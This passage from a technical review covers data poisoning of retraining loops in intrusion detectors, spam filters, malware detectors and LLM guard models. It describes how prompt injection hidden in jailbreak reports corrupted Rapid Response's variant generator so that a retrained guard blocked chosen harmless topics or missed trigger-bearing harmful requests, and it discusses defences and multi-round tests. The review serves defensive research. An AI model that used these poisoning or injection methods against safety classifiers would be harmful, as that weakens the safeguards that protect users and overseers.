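Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, face the same problem when they retrain on unfamiliar traffic. Traffic from a new application and a poisoned sample can both look unlike the old training data. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues warn in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) that a detector that retrains on everything unfamiliar could acquire a backdoor. Their experiments did not test this, because they started with detectors that already had one.

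They tested a way to separate the two kinds of unfamiliar input. The defender repeatedly replaces important parts of an input with values from other samples and measures how much the detector's "malicious" score changes. If the input contains a trigger, the replacements often destroy it and the score changes sharply.

In one test, the researchers left Gmail traffic out of the training data so that it would count as new. At a moderate level of noise, the score changed by about 225% for traffic with the trigger, 150% for Gmail and 25–75% for familiar traffic. The best threshold across the eight poisoned detectors was a change of about 140% to 160%. Gmail's average falls within that range, so a defender using such a threshold would probably discard some legitimate new traffic as poison.

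An existing detector of triggered inputs did worse on unfamiliar traffic. Its error rate was 32% in ordinary tests and 72% on Gmail.

The noise test works only if the detector already responds to the trigger. When the first poisoned samples reach a clean detector, the trigger doesn't affect the score, so removing it should change the score little. The method could stop an attacker from using or reinforcing a backdoor, but probably not from planting one. Yudin and colleagues also kept only traffic detectors on which the backdoor worked at least 75% of the time, and a weaker backdoor would give a weaker signal.

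An attacker may need to poison very little of the training data. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports backdoors with high success rates after poisoning 0.001% of the training data, which would be 100 samples in 10 million.

Poison can also persist after the update that introduced it. Many systems that learn continually keep a replay buffer, a store of old examples that they reuse in every update to prevent forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corruption of this store affects all later updates. Deleting the store is no solution, because old samples can also protect a system, as they protected the worm filters against red herrings. The defender needs to be able to find and remove particular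 examples.

### Poisoning a guard model through attack reports

Rapid Response retrains a guard on machine-written variants of jailbreaks that got past it. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang and colleagues attacked the model that writes these variants. They hid instructions in working jailbreaks, a form of prompt injection. The model then wrote harmless prompts of the attacker's choice instead of new jailbreaks, and those harmless prompts entered the guard's training data labelled "unsafe".

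Checking that each report describes a real attack doesn't expose the poisoned ones, because they describe real attacks too. An automated judge rated 97% of the poisoned reports as harmful, compared with 90% of the clean ones. Red herrings are similar in that they arrive in real copies of a worm.

The experiment used 900 reports, 300 for each of three kinds of jailbreak. The generator turned these into 3,000 variants, which made up half of the 6,000 training examples. The other half were ordinary queries from WildChat. The attacker controlled 18 of the reports. Each report produced three or four variants, so at most 72 training examples were poisoned, or about 1%.

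The variants increase the attacker's influence, but by less than the paper suggests when it describes one input expanding into hundreds of poisoned examples. In the experiment, the generator multiplied clean reports by the same factor, so the attacker's 2% of the reports became at most about 2% of the examples labelled "unsafe". The number of poisoned examples did grow, and that may matter more than their share if guards behave like the language models that Souly and colleagues tested.

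The danger is greater when reports are scarce. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variants of each strategy from as few as one observed jailbreak. If that report were poisoned, it could corrupt every example of the strategy.

### What the poisoned guard blocked

Huang and colleagues retrained the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. After retraining on clean data, it blocked almost none of the harmless test questions. After retraining on data that was about 1% poison, it blocked nearly all harmless questions of the type the attacker had chosen.

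| What the attacker targeted | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice format | 100% |
| JSON, a data format | 100% |
| Plain text | 91% |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High-school biology | 47% |

The guard blocked an average of 77.8% of questions on the five subjects and 4.7% of questions on other subjects. The attack on formats also worked on a set of questions that the attacker had taken no examples from.

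Most of these attacks had little effect on questions they didn't target, but some affected them more. A guard poisoned to block multiple-choice questions also blocked about 22% of the plain-text ones. In another test, where the attacker targeted harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT, the guard blocked 98% of those queries and 19% of queries that mentioned Claude, a competing assistant.

An attack that makes the guard block one uncommon subject, such as law, is hard to notice because it barely changes the overall false positive rate. Resetting the guard's threshold using ordinary queries would not fix the problem, since few of those queries are about law.

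The evidence for a broader attack is less consistent. According to the paper's introduction, 1% poison made the guard block up to 88% of ordinary queries, but a results chart shows only 39–50% blocked with 5% poison.

Attackers can also use poisoned reports to make the guard miss harmful prompts, with false negative rates of up to 96%.

These results come from a reconstruction of Rapid Response that used Google's Gemini models as the generator. They do not show how a production system would fare, which depends partly on how it receives reports. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists three sources of reports: software that reviews past conversations, a programme that pays researchers to report jailbreaks, and outside firms that watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic then ranks the jailbreaks by severity and aims to strengthen its classifiers within days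 to weeks. An attacker could try to plant a report through any of these sources, but would not control which reports Anthropic used or how many variants it made from them.

### Screening the reports or replacing the generator

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In one, a language model screened each report for hidden instructions before the generator received it. This model wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean reports and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. The miss rate varied with the attack, reaching 24.1% for poison aimed at coding tasks.

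At a miss rate of 10.3%, about two of the 18 poisoned reports would get past the screen, adding six to eight training examples. The researchers did not retrain a guard on so few examples, so it's unclear how much damage they would do. An attacker could also compensate by sending about 175 poisoned reports, of which 18 would get through on average.

The screening model was much better at detecting poisoned reports than at cleaning them. In 35% of the cases it caught, it deleted the whole text, and in 56% it left parts of the injection behind. Discarding suspicious reports is simpler, and at a false alarm rate of 3.8% the defender would lose few good ones.

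The other defence was to replace the generator with Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. In the test on professional law, the share of harmless questions blocked fell from 98% to 0%. But the attack used fixed, handwritten instructions that nobody adapted to SecAlign. Huang and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have broken SecAlign in other studies, so the 0% shows only that SecAlign ignored these instructions.

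Even so, removing the injection makes the attack much weaker. When the researchers added product names to the jailbreaks without any injection, the guard blocked only 6% to 9.5% of harmless queries that mentioned those products. Changing the generator may also do little harm to the guard's performance, since Peng and colleagues found that guards trained on variants from weaker models still did well.

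The false positives come from harmless prompts labelled "unsafe", so a third defence could be to have a second model check each variant and remove any that ask for nothing harmful. Huang and colleagues mention such a filter but did not test it. They warn that it could also remove unusual jailbreaks, which are among the most useful examples. The filter might not stop every attack that makes the guard miss harmful prompts, and an attacker might write instructions to fool it.

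### Whether a fast loop has to be easy to poison

Huang and colleagues argue that a system like Rapid Response cannot combine fast adaptation to new attacks, broad generalisation that keeps it useful for harmless queries, and resistance to poisoned training data. In their view, current designs provide the first two but sacrifice the third.

Their experiments give some support to this. The step that lets the guard learn from a few reports also turns 18 poisoned reports into dozens of poisoned examples. Because the guard generalises, the damage also spreads to questions that were never in the training data.

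But the paper doesn't prove that the three properties are incompatible, and one of its results is evidence that they aren't. Replacing the generator stopped the attack on law questions without removing any step from the loop. To establish a trade-off, the researchers would have to show that every effective defence makes the loop slower or the guard less accurate. They did not measure how well the guard trained with SecAlign caught new jailbreaks.

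Theory suggests that learning from few examples can even help against poisoning. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, then the number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate in a training set of size N is at most on the order of

N/n

The reasoning is that if one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n will contain about one poisoned example. If N = 6,000 and we ignore constant factors, a task that takes 1,000 examples to learn could tolerate about six poisoned ones, and a task that takes ten could tolerate about 600. These are conjectured upper limits, so a real guard may fail with far fewer.

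The formula also suggests that speed and safety do conflict when a defender has few independent reports. N is closer to the number of independent reports than to the number of training examples, because one poisoned report can corrupt all of its variants, even if there are a thousand. A defender who retrains after the first report has an N of about one and nothing to compare the report with. Waiting for reports from several unrelated sources makes poisoning harder but leaves the new jailbreak usable for longer. The defender can reduce this exposure by blocking close copies of the jailbreak at once and retraining later.

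### Who supplies the label

The attacks in these experiments differ mainly in how the poisoned examples get their labels.

| Experiment | Source of the label | How the poison gets in | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolejš and colleagues | Automatic, and wrong by assumption | Malware enters as "harmless" | Recall falls from 94.7% to 86.0% |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Antivirus engines | Small changes reverse the engines' verdict | Detectors misclassify 92% of 60 targets |
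| Yang, Lie and Papernot | Human reviewers, always correct | Harmless programs contain a trigger | Up to 16 points more malware passes, sometimes none |
| Huang and colleagues | Each variant inherits "unsafe" from its report | The generator writes harmless prompts | Guard blocks 98% of harmless law questions |

The experiments measured different things, so their effects are not directly comparable. Correct labels made the poison in the first experiment almost harmless. But in some tests, triggers in harmless programs still helped more malware get past the classifier, even though human reviewers had labelled those programs correctly. Where software supplied the label, attackers could target a particular program or subject and usually succeed.

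In Rapid Response, the defender checks the report but trains the guard on the variants. Bi-Iocane exploits a similar mismatch, because the antivirus engines base the label on a few bytes that have little effect on the detector. A defender can reduce both mismatches by checking what each example does before training on it, either by running a program in isolation or by testing whether a language model gives a harmful answer to a jailbreak variant.

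Such checks are slower than an antivirus scan, so a defender may only have time to run them on a sample of the data. They also can't detect a harmless program that carries a trigger, because its label is already correct. The defender has to counter that kind of poison by limiting how many examples can come from one source or one group of near-identical files.

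## Checking each update and testing the whole loop

A limit on how much one source can contribute works only if the defender knows where each training example came from. Checking an update therefore starts with recording the source of each example, before any retraining.

### Tracing each example and limiting each source

For every flagged input, the defender should store the sender, the time, the detector or person that flagged it, the version of the model in use and the source of the label. Each machine-written variant should also have a link to the report it was generated from. In the attack on Rapid Response, the generator turned jailbreak reports into harmless law questions with no visible connection to them. If the defender later discovered that a report was poisoned, they could identify the training examples to delete only from the stored links. Screening the reports beforehand reduces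 this work but misses some of the poison.

Suppose 200 senders supply 1,000 flagged inputs, and one of them sent 300. If the defender keeps at most ten inputs per sender, and no other sender exceeds that limit, this sender's share falls from 30% to 1.4%. But an attacker with 30 accounts could still get all 300 inputs in. The defender therefore also needs limits based on something harder to multiply than accounts, such as a limit for each group of near-identical inputs. Fixed limits are safer than percentages, which let an attacker add more examples as the pool grows.

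Rapid Response can't easily limit each report's influence, because it may have to generate 1,000 variants from a single report. But there are so few reports that a person can read each one before it goes to the generator.

### Labels, features and matched examples

Labels should come from something the attacker can't write, such as a trusted reviewer or the observed effect of running a program. This doesn't prevent clean-label poisoning, because crafted examples can keep their original labels. *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes adding ten features from a piece of malware, such as permission requests, to each of a set of harmless Android apps and submitting the results to VirusTotal. Of 11,847 crafted apps whose originals VirusTotal considered harmless, 89% kept that label.

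The StingRay attack uses such apps to make a detector classify one chosen piece of malware as safe. It succeeded half the time on the Android detector, but only 6% of the time on a system that predicted which software flaws criminals would exploit. That system combined Twitter posts, which the attacker could write, with vulnerability databases, which they couldn't change. Using features that the attacker can't control may therefore help a defender as much as using labels that are out of the attacker's control.

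A defender should also add similar harmless examples to the training data with each new attack example, for the reason the pop-up detector showed. In the poisoned guard's training data, most law questions were labelled "unsafe", so the guard learned to block them. Before retraining, a defender can search for subjects, formats and names that appear almost exclusively under one label, then add examples of them with the other label.

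Huang and colleagues found a less noticeable way to exploit this imbalance. In their Omission Attack, they took ordinary queries that mentioned Harry Potter characters, removed the mentions and got the remaining text into the training data labelled "unsafe". The characters then appeared only in harmless training text, so the guard learned to treat them as a sign of safety. When the researchers put a passage full of the characters' names in front of harmful requests, the guard missed 87% of them, compared with 6% for a guard retrained without poison.

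Inspecting the poisoned examples would not reveal the topic, because the attacker had removed it from them. The defender would need to add harmful requests that mention many harmless topics, and could still miss the one the attacker chose.

### The spam attack behind Reject On Negative Impact

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tests whether adding an example to the training data makes the model worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues designed it after finding an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, 2008).

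SpamBayes learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. If a word appears in a share s of the spam and a share h of the legitimate emails, its basic score is

score = s / (s + h)

A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value and combines the most informative scores into a verdict of "legitimate", "unsure" or "spam".

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam that contains a whole dictionary. The recipient correctly labels it as spam, and retraining raises the spam score of every word in it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the attacker adds 101 dictionary emails. Without the adjustment for rare words, the scores of two ordinary words change as follows.

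| Word appears in | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 20 legitimate emails and 2 spam emails | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The attack most affects less common words, which are often the most informative about a particular person's mail. In an experiment with a training set of this size, 101 emails containing 90,000 common words from online newsgroups made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

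The attack added only 204 emails, but together they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other training emails. A limit on email length would have stopped this version, although an attacker could spread the words over more emails.

### How RONI works

To test a candidate email Q, Nelson and colleagues' version of RONI does the following.

1. Draw a training set T of 20 emails and a validation set V of 50 from the existing mail.
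2. Train one filter on T and another on T plus Q.
3. Count how many emails in V each filter classifies correctly.
4. Repeat this with five random draws and average the difference.
5. Leave Q out of the training data if it lowers the number of correct answers by more than a set threshold.

The training sets are small so that one email can have a measurable effect. In a set of 10,000 emails, even a dictionary email might have too little effect to stand out.

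Every type of dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails in V by at least 6.8 on average. None of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values separated the two groups perfectly.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, ran a larger test. They set the threshold at three standard deviations below the median effect of ordinary emails. RONI again rejected every dictionary email, but it also rejected about 3% of ordinary emails. A filter trained on the rest recognised 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%. It caught 87% of spam, up from 80%, so some of the rejected emails had probably been confusing the filter.

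RONI requires a lot of computation because it trains several models for every candidate. It increased training time about a hundredfold in Barreno and colleagues' unoptimised experiments. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) propose a method that requires less. They train one model on everything, remove the examples whose labels it assigns the lowest probability, and retrain, repeating the process if necessary. They tested the method on poison with wrong labels. It would probably miss dictionary emails, whose "spam" label is correct.

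RONI may also reject the examples that the loop most needs for training. Barreno and colleagues warn that a new type of spam can resemble legitimate mail more than old spam, so training on it may lower accuracy on the existing emails. A defender should review rejected examples from confirmed attacks instead of deleting them automatically.

### Poison that does harm only in combination

RONI works poorly against focused attacks, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. This spam barely changes how the filter classifies other mail, so RONI detects little harm on the validation set. Even when the attacker guessed every word of the target message, RONI removed only 25% of the attack emails, and the filter still marked the target as "spam" or "unsure" 79% of the time.

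StingRay avoids RONI more deliberately. The attacker tests each crafted app and keeps only those that do little harm individually. Suppose a piece of malware scores 3 points above the blocking threshold, and each poisoned app lowers its score by 0.05. No single app changes a decision, so RONI measures no harm, but 61 of them together lower the score by 3.05, which is enough to get the malware through.

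Successful StingRay attacks used 77 apps on average, in a training set of about 85,000. RONI often failed to finish on this detector, and it detected none of the poison in the 97 successful attacks where it did finish. A version of RONI that measured each app's effect on the chosen malware corrected only 15% of the attacks and required the defender to already know which malware had got through.

A defender could apply RONI to everything from one sender, or to a group of similar inputs, instead of to each example separately. This would reveal the harm that poisoned examples cause together if the groups contained enough of the poison and the validation set contained inputs like the attacker's target. A limit of ten apps per sender would also force an attacker who needed 77 apps to use at least eight accounts.

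### Isolating suspicious groups in security data

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to examine groups when the defender has no trusted data. The five-step method targets clean-label backdoors in detectors of malware and malicious traffic.

1. Train a decision tree and keep only the features that most affect its decisions. In the network-traffic tests, this reduced about 1,100 features to four.
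2. Cluster the examples labelled harmless according to those features. The clustering algorithm, OPTICS, finds dense regions of similar examples.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the examples labelled malicious.
4. Measure the model's average error on each remaining cluster. Add the clusters with the lowest error to the training set, 5% of the clusters at a time, and retrain after each addition.
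5. Stop when the training set contains 80% of the clusters. Either discard the rest or "patch" them by replacing their most important features with values from the accepted clusters.

The early models are trained on few or no harmless examples with the trigger, so they should make larger errors on poisoned clusters, and the procedure should leave those clusters until last. It requires around 16 retrainings, which is practical for decision trees but takes a lot of compute for large neural networks.

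The 2025 version of the paper reports the following results for a detector that uses decision trees to identify botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The figures are percentages, and the F1 scores are for ordinary test data.

| Poison in training data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, discarding | Attack success, patching | F1, discarding | F1, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
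| 0.1 | 50.7 | 0 | 0 | 85.9 | 90.6 |
| 0.5 | 85.8 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 88.5 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 0 | 9.3 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 0 | 11.0 | 96.5 | 95.3 |

Severi and colleagues conclude that patching generally gives a higher F1 than discarding whole clusters, but it did so at only two of the five poison levels. Its advantage is that it performs more steadily, since discarding clusters sometimes removed useful data.

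Two filters designed for images did much worse on the same data with a neural network. When one of them, Spectral Signatures, removed 1,000 examples from a training set with 0.5% poison, only 4.8 of them were poisoned on average, compared with about five if the examples had been removed at random.

The clustering method also had weak results. With a neural network as the detector, F1 after discarding was only 46% to 65%. A stealthier trigger, designed to resemble real traffic, left 31% to 65% of the poison in the accepted clusters, though the researchers say such triggers are less effective to begin with. They also discuss attacks that use less important features or hide poison in the largest cluster, but did not test these attacks.

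The method treats every example labelled malicious as clean, so it can find triggers in the harmless training data but not decoys in a flagged pool where every input is labelled "attack". A defender could try clustering the flagged inputs instead, but these tests don't show whether that would work.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

After retraining, the defender should run the old and new models on the same trusted inputs and examine every decision that changed. These inputs must not come from the flagged pool. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the validation set used to decide when to stop training also contained poisoned examples, so a guard could score well by learning the poison. The allergy attacks on worm filters showed that the trusted set also needs regular additions to keep up with new content.

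An overall average can hide severe damage to a small group. Suppose law questions make up 0.5% of harmless traffic, and an update makes the guard block 98% of them without affecting anything else. The total false positive rate rises by

0.005 × 98 = 0.49 percentage points

A random test set of 1,000 harmless queries would contain about five law questions. If the guard normally blocks 3% of harmless queries, its block counts on two random samples of 1,000 would typically differ by seven or eight by chance, so the five extra blocks would be easy to miss. Running both models on the same 1,000 queries removes this variation, but five changed decisions may still look like ordinary noise.

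| Test set | Law questions | Newly blocked | Rise in measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random harmless queries | 5 | about 5 | 0.49 points |
| 10,000 random harmless queries | 50 | 49 | 0.49 points |
| 100 harmless law questions | 100 | 98 | 98 points |

The calculation assumes that the damage stays within the group. Huang and colleagues' attacks on academic subjects also blocked some questions on other subjects. If the same happened in ordinary traffic, an overall test might reveal it. But another of their attacks blocked every prompt from a set of programming tasks and none of the ordinary WildChat queries, so a test on WildChat alone would have shown no damage.

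The number of test queries a group needs depends on the smallest damage the defender wants to find. If an update newly blocks a share p of the group, the chance that n random queries from it show no change is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 10%, 29 queries reduce this chance to just under 5%. Testing 200 groups this way would take 5,800 queries, far fewer than a random sample would need to cover rare groups equally well. Among so many groups, some will show changes by chance, so the defender should repeat the test on new queries from those groups before rejecting the update.

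The groups should include subjects, formats, languages, product names and any feature unusually common in the latest training examples. To find attacks like the Omission Attack, the defender also has to combine known harmful requests with harmless topics and check whether the new guard misses more of them. Stopping updates when false alarms rise, as Kloft and Laskov suggest, would protect a small group only if the defender applied the limit to each group separately.

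### Checking the threshold

Rapid Response resets its blocking threshold after each update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) gives further evidence that this is necessary, even when the update is harmless. After model updates, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate no longer produced that rate, although the ranking of inputs stayed the same.

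The harmless examples used to reset the threshold also need protection. Suppose the defender sets the threshold so that 5% of 1,000 stored harmless prompts score above it, and an attacker then adds 25 high-scoring prompts to the store. When the defender resets the threshold to 5%, about 51 of the 1,025 prompts score above it, including the attacker's 25. Only 26 of the original prompts do, so the real false positive rate is 2.6%, and the higher threshold lets more attacks through.

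Resetting the threshold can also hide damage to the model. When Nelson and colleagues reset SpamBayes's thresholds after a dictionary attack, the filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam. But it now marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training data.

### Delayed release and rollback

Before the new model takes over, the defender can run it on live inputs without acting on its answers. This takes extra computation but gives the defender more evidence than releasing the model to a few users. On a service with 100,000 harmless queries a day, a trial on 1% of traffic would include about five law questions a day, while a silent trial on all traffic would include 500. The defender would still have to review a sample of the cases where the old and new models disagree, because some would be attacks that only the new model catches.

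A silent trial can't reveal a backdoor if the attacker waits until after the release to use its trigger. The trial also leaves the latest attack usable for longer, unless a temporary rule blocks close copies of that attack.

If the new model causes harm after release, the defender needs to restore the previous one quickly, which requires keeping the old model together with its threshold, filter rules and list of training examples. Restoring only the model may not be enough if the harmful update also changed the detector that selects flagged inputs. If the update used LoRA, removing the added weights restores the earlier guard exactly.

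Rollback can benefit an attacker too. If the withdrawn update also taught the guard to stop a real jailbreak, that jailbreak works again. An attacker could poison an update to get the defender to withdraw it. Temporary rules against known attacks should therefore stay in place during a rollback.

### Retraining from a trusted model

In the simplest loop, each model starts from the one before it. If Pₜ is the set of flagged examples accepted in round t, then

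Mₜ = train(Mₜ₋₁, Pₜ)

Deleting a poisoned example from P₁ later does not remove what M₁ learned from it, and every later model may inherit the damage. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that backdoors can survive several rounds of retraining. The alternative is to start each time from a trusted model M₀ and use all the accepted examples:

Mₜ = train(M₀, P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₜ)

If the defender finds poison from the first round, deleting it and retraining from M₀ removes its effect on the model. Keeping the old examples also helps against red herrings.

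Retraining from M₀ takes more compute as the pool grows. With 1,000 new examples per round, ten rounds of the simple method means processing 10,000 examples, while retraining from M₀ means processing 55,000. A defender could limit the extra compute by occasionally replacing M₀ with a newer model that has passed stricter tests and been in use long enough for hidden faults to appear.

Retraining from M₀ can't remove poison that nobody has found, because each new model learns it again. M₀ must also be trustworthy, which the buyer of a suspect image classifier can't assume.

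### Testing several rounds with an attacker

A test of one update can't show how errors accumulate or how an attacker responds. Losing 0.2 percentage points of accuracy seems negligible in one round, but 50 such losses would add up to 10 points. A test of the whole loop can follow Barreno and colleagues' description of attack and retraining as a game in which the attacker chooses data and the defender chooses how to train.

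1. Fix the starting model, detector, labelling method, update schedule and release checks before the test begins.
2. Give the attacker a budget, such as 50 accounts and 500 inputs per round, and mix these inputs with recorded ordinary traffic.
3. Let the loop flag, label, check and retrain as it would in use, including its mistakes. The experimenters must not correct labels that the real system would get wrong.
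4. Measure the new model on private test data that never enters the loop.
5. Show the attacker the update, or at least let the attacker query the new model, and allow time to change the attack.
6. Repeat for at least ten rounds, with a legitimate change in traffic partway through.

Testers should run the whole loop against four kinds of attacker separately. The first changes a real attack after each update to get past the detector. The second sends decoys to corrupt the flagged pool and make the next model block a harmless group. The third is patient and keeps each change small. The fourth tries to make the defender reject good updates or roll them back.

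The test should vary what the attacker knows. When StingRay's attacker knew only some of the features used by the Android detector, the attack's success rate fell from 50% to at most 12%. A test against such an attacker may measure the value of secrecy more than the strength of the defence, so one version should give the attacker full knowledge.

Two further runs help to interpret the results. One runs the loop without an attacker to show how much harm it does by itself. The other keeps the same attackers but never updates the model, to show whether updating is better than leaving the model alone.

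| Record in every round | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Attack success on old, current and unseen attacks | Forgetting, and whether the update works beyond known examples |
| False positive rate overall and in the worst-affected group | Damage to harmless inputs |
| Attacker's share of the flagged pool and of the accepted training data | Whether the data checks remove poison |
| Share of genuine new attacks that the checks reject | Whether the checks stop the loop from learning |
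| Successful attacks before the update takes effect | The cost of delay |
| Difference from the original trusted model | Slow changes that one-round comparisons miss |
| Computing time and human review time | Whether the defender could afford the loop |

The total number of successful attacks and wrongly blocked inputs over all rounds matters more than the numbers in the final round, because a loop may finish with a good model after failing for most of the test.

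### Common faults in published tests

The November 2025 review *SoK* shows gaps in published tests of backdoor defences. About 73% of the defences it covers were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain very small images, while only about 20% were tested on the much larger ImageNet. The five most commonly tested attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

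The reviewers ran 15 defences in about 2,800 successful experiments. On ImageNet, only MetaSift removed the backdoors while keeping accuracy high. But it reduced accuracy to between 9% and 13% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. Good results on one dataset were therefore poor evidence of how a defence would perform on another, even one with smaller images. The reviewers used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved some results.

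Several defences reduced accuracy even when the data contained no poison. On clean CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 82% under one defence, 40% under another and 4% under a third. This is one of the most important measurements for a loop that runs continuously, since most rounds may contain no attack.

Across ten identical runs of one experiment, the attack success rate also varied widely for more than half of the defences. Results from a multi-round test are likely to vary even more, because a different set of flagged inputs in the first round changes every later round. Researchers should repeat the entire sequence and report the spread of results.

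Even when researchers test an adaptive attacker, the attacker usually changes the trigger or the poisoned training data to avoid the defence, as in NNoculation's tests, rather than trying to corrupt the flagged pool.

### Which loops researchers have attacked

The table compares the main systems by what they learn from. It includes Autograph, a worm-signature generator that Nelson and colleagues identify as the target of Chung and Mok's allergy attack. "No" means the system's own tests did not include an attack on its updates; it does not indicate whether one would succeed. The tests with the most rounds, such as the worm that dropped one feature per update, used simple detectors. Huang and colleagues attacked a modern guard model, but for only one round of retraining.

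| System | What it retrains on | Who or what supplies the label | Has anyone attacked the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | Suspicious and innocuous network traffic | A first, less accurate classifier | Yes, with decoys and red herrings |
| Autograph | Traffic from suspicious machines | The sender's behaviour | Yes, to block harmless traffic |
| SpamBayes | Received email | Users or administrators | Yes, with dictionary and focused attacks |
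| Centroid detector | Inputs it accepts | The detector itself | Yes, with slow poisoning |
| PCA network detector | Traffic it doesn't flag | The detector itself | Yes, with chaff over several weeks |
| Malware detectors trained on VirusTotal labels | Files from public collections | Antivirus engines | Yes, by reversing the engines' verdicts |
| Malware detector with drift detection | Up to 500 unusual files | Human reviewers | Yes, with correctly labelled poison |
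| NNoculation | Clean images with imitated triggers | The clean validation set | No, attackers only changed triggers |
| RAID | Flagged images that pass a filter | The system labels all of them "poisoned" | No, only new triggers over time |
| AdaptiveGuard | Unfamiliar prompts | Known answers in the tests, no method for live use | No |
| Rapid Response | Variants of reported jailbreaks, with ordinary queries | Variants inherit "unsafe" from the report | Yes, by Huang and colleagues |
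| Kaneko and colleagues' prompt rewriter | Prompts that the main model refuses | The main model's refusal | No, attackers only searched for jailbreaks |
| CAITLYN | Missed attacks, from which it writes rules | Known answers in the tests | No, an attacker only reworded blocked attacks |
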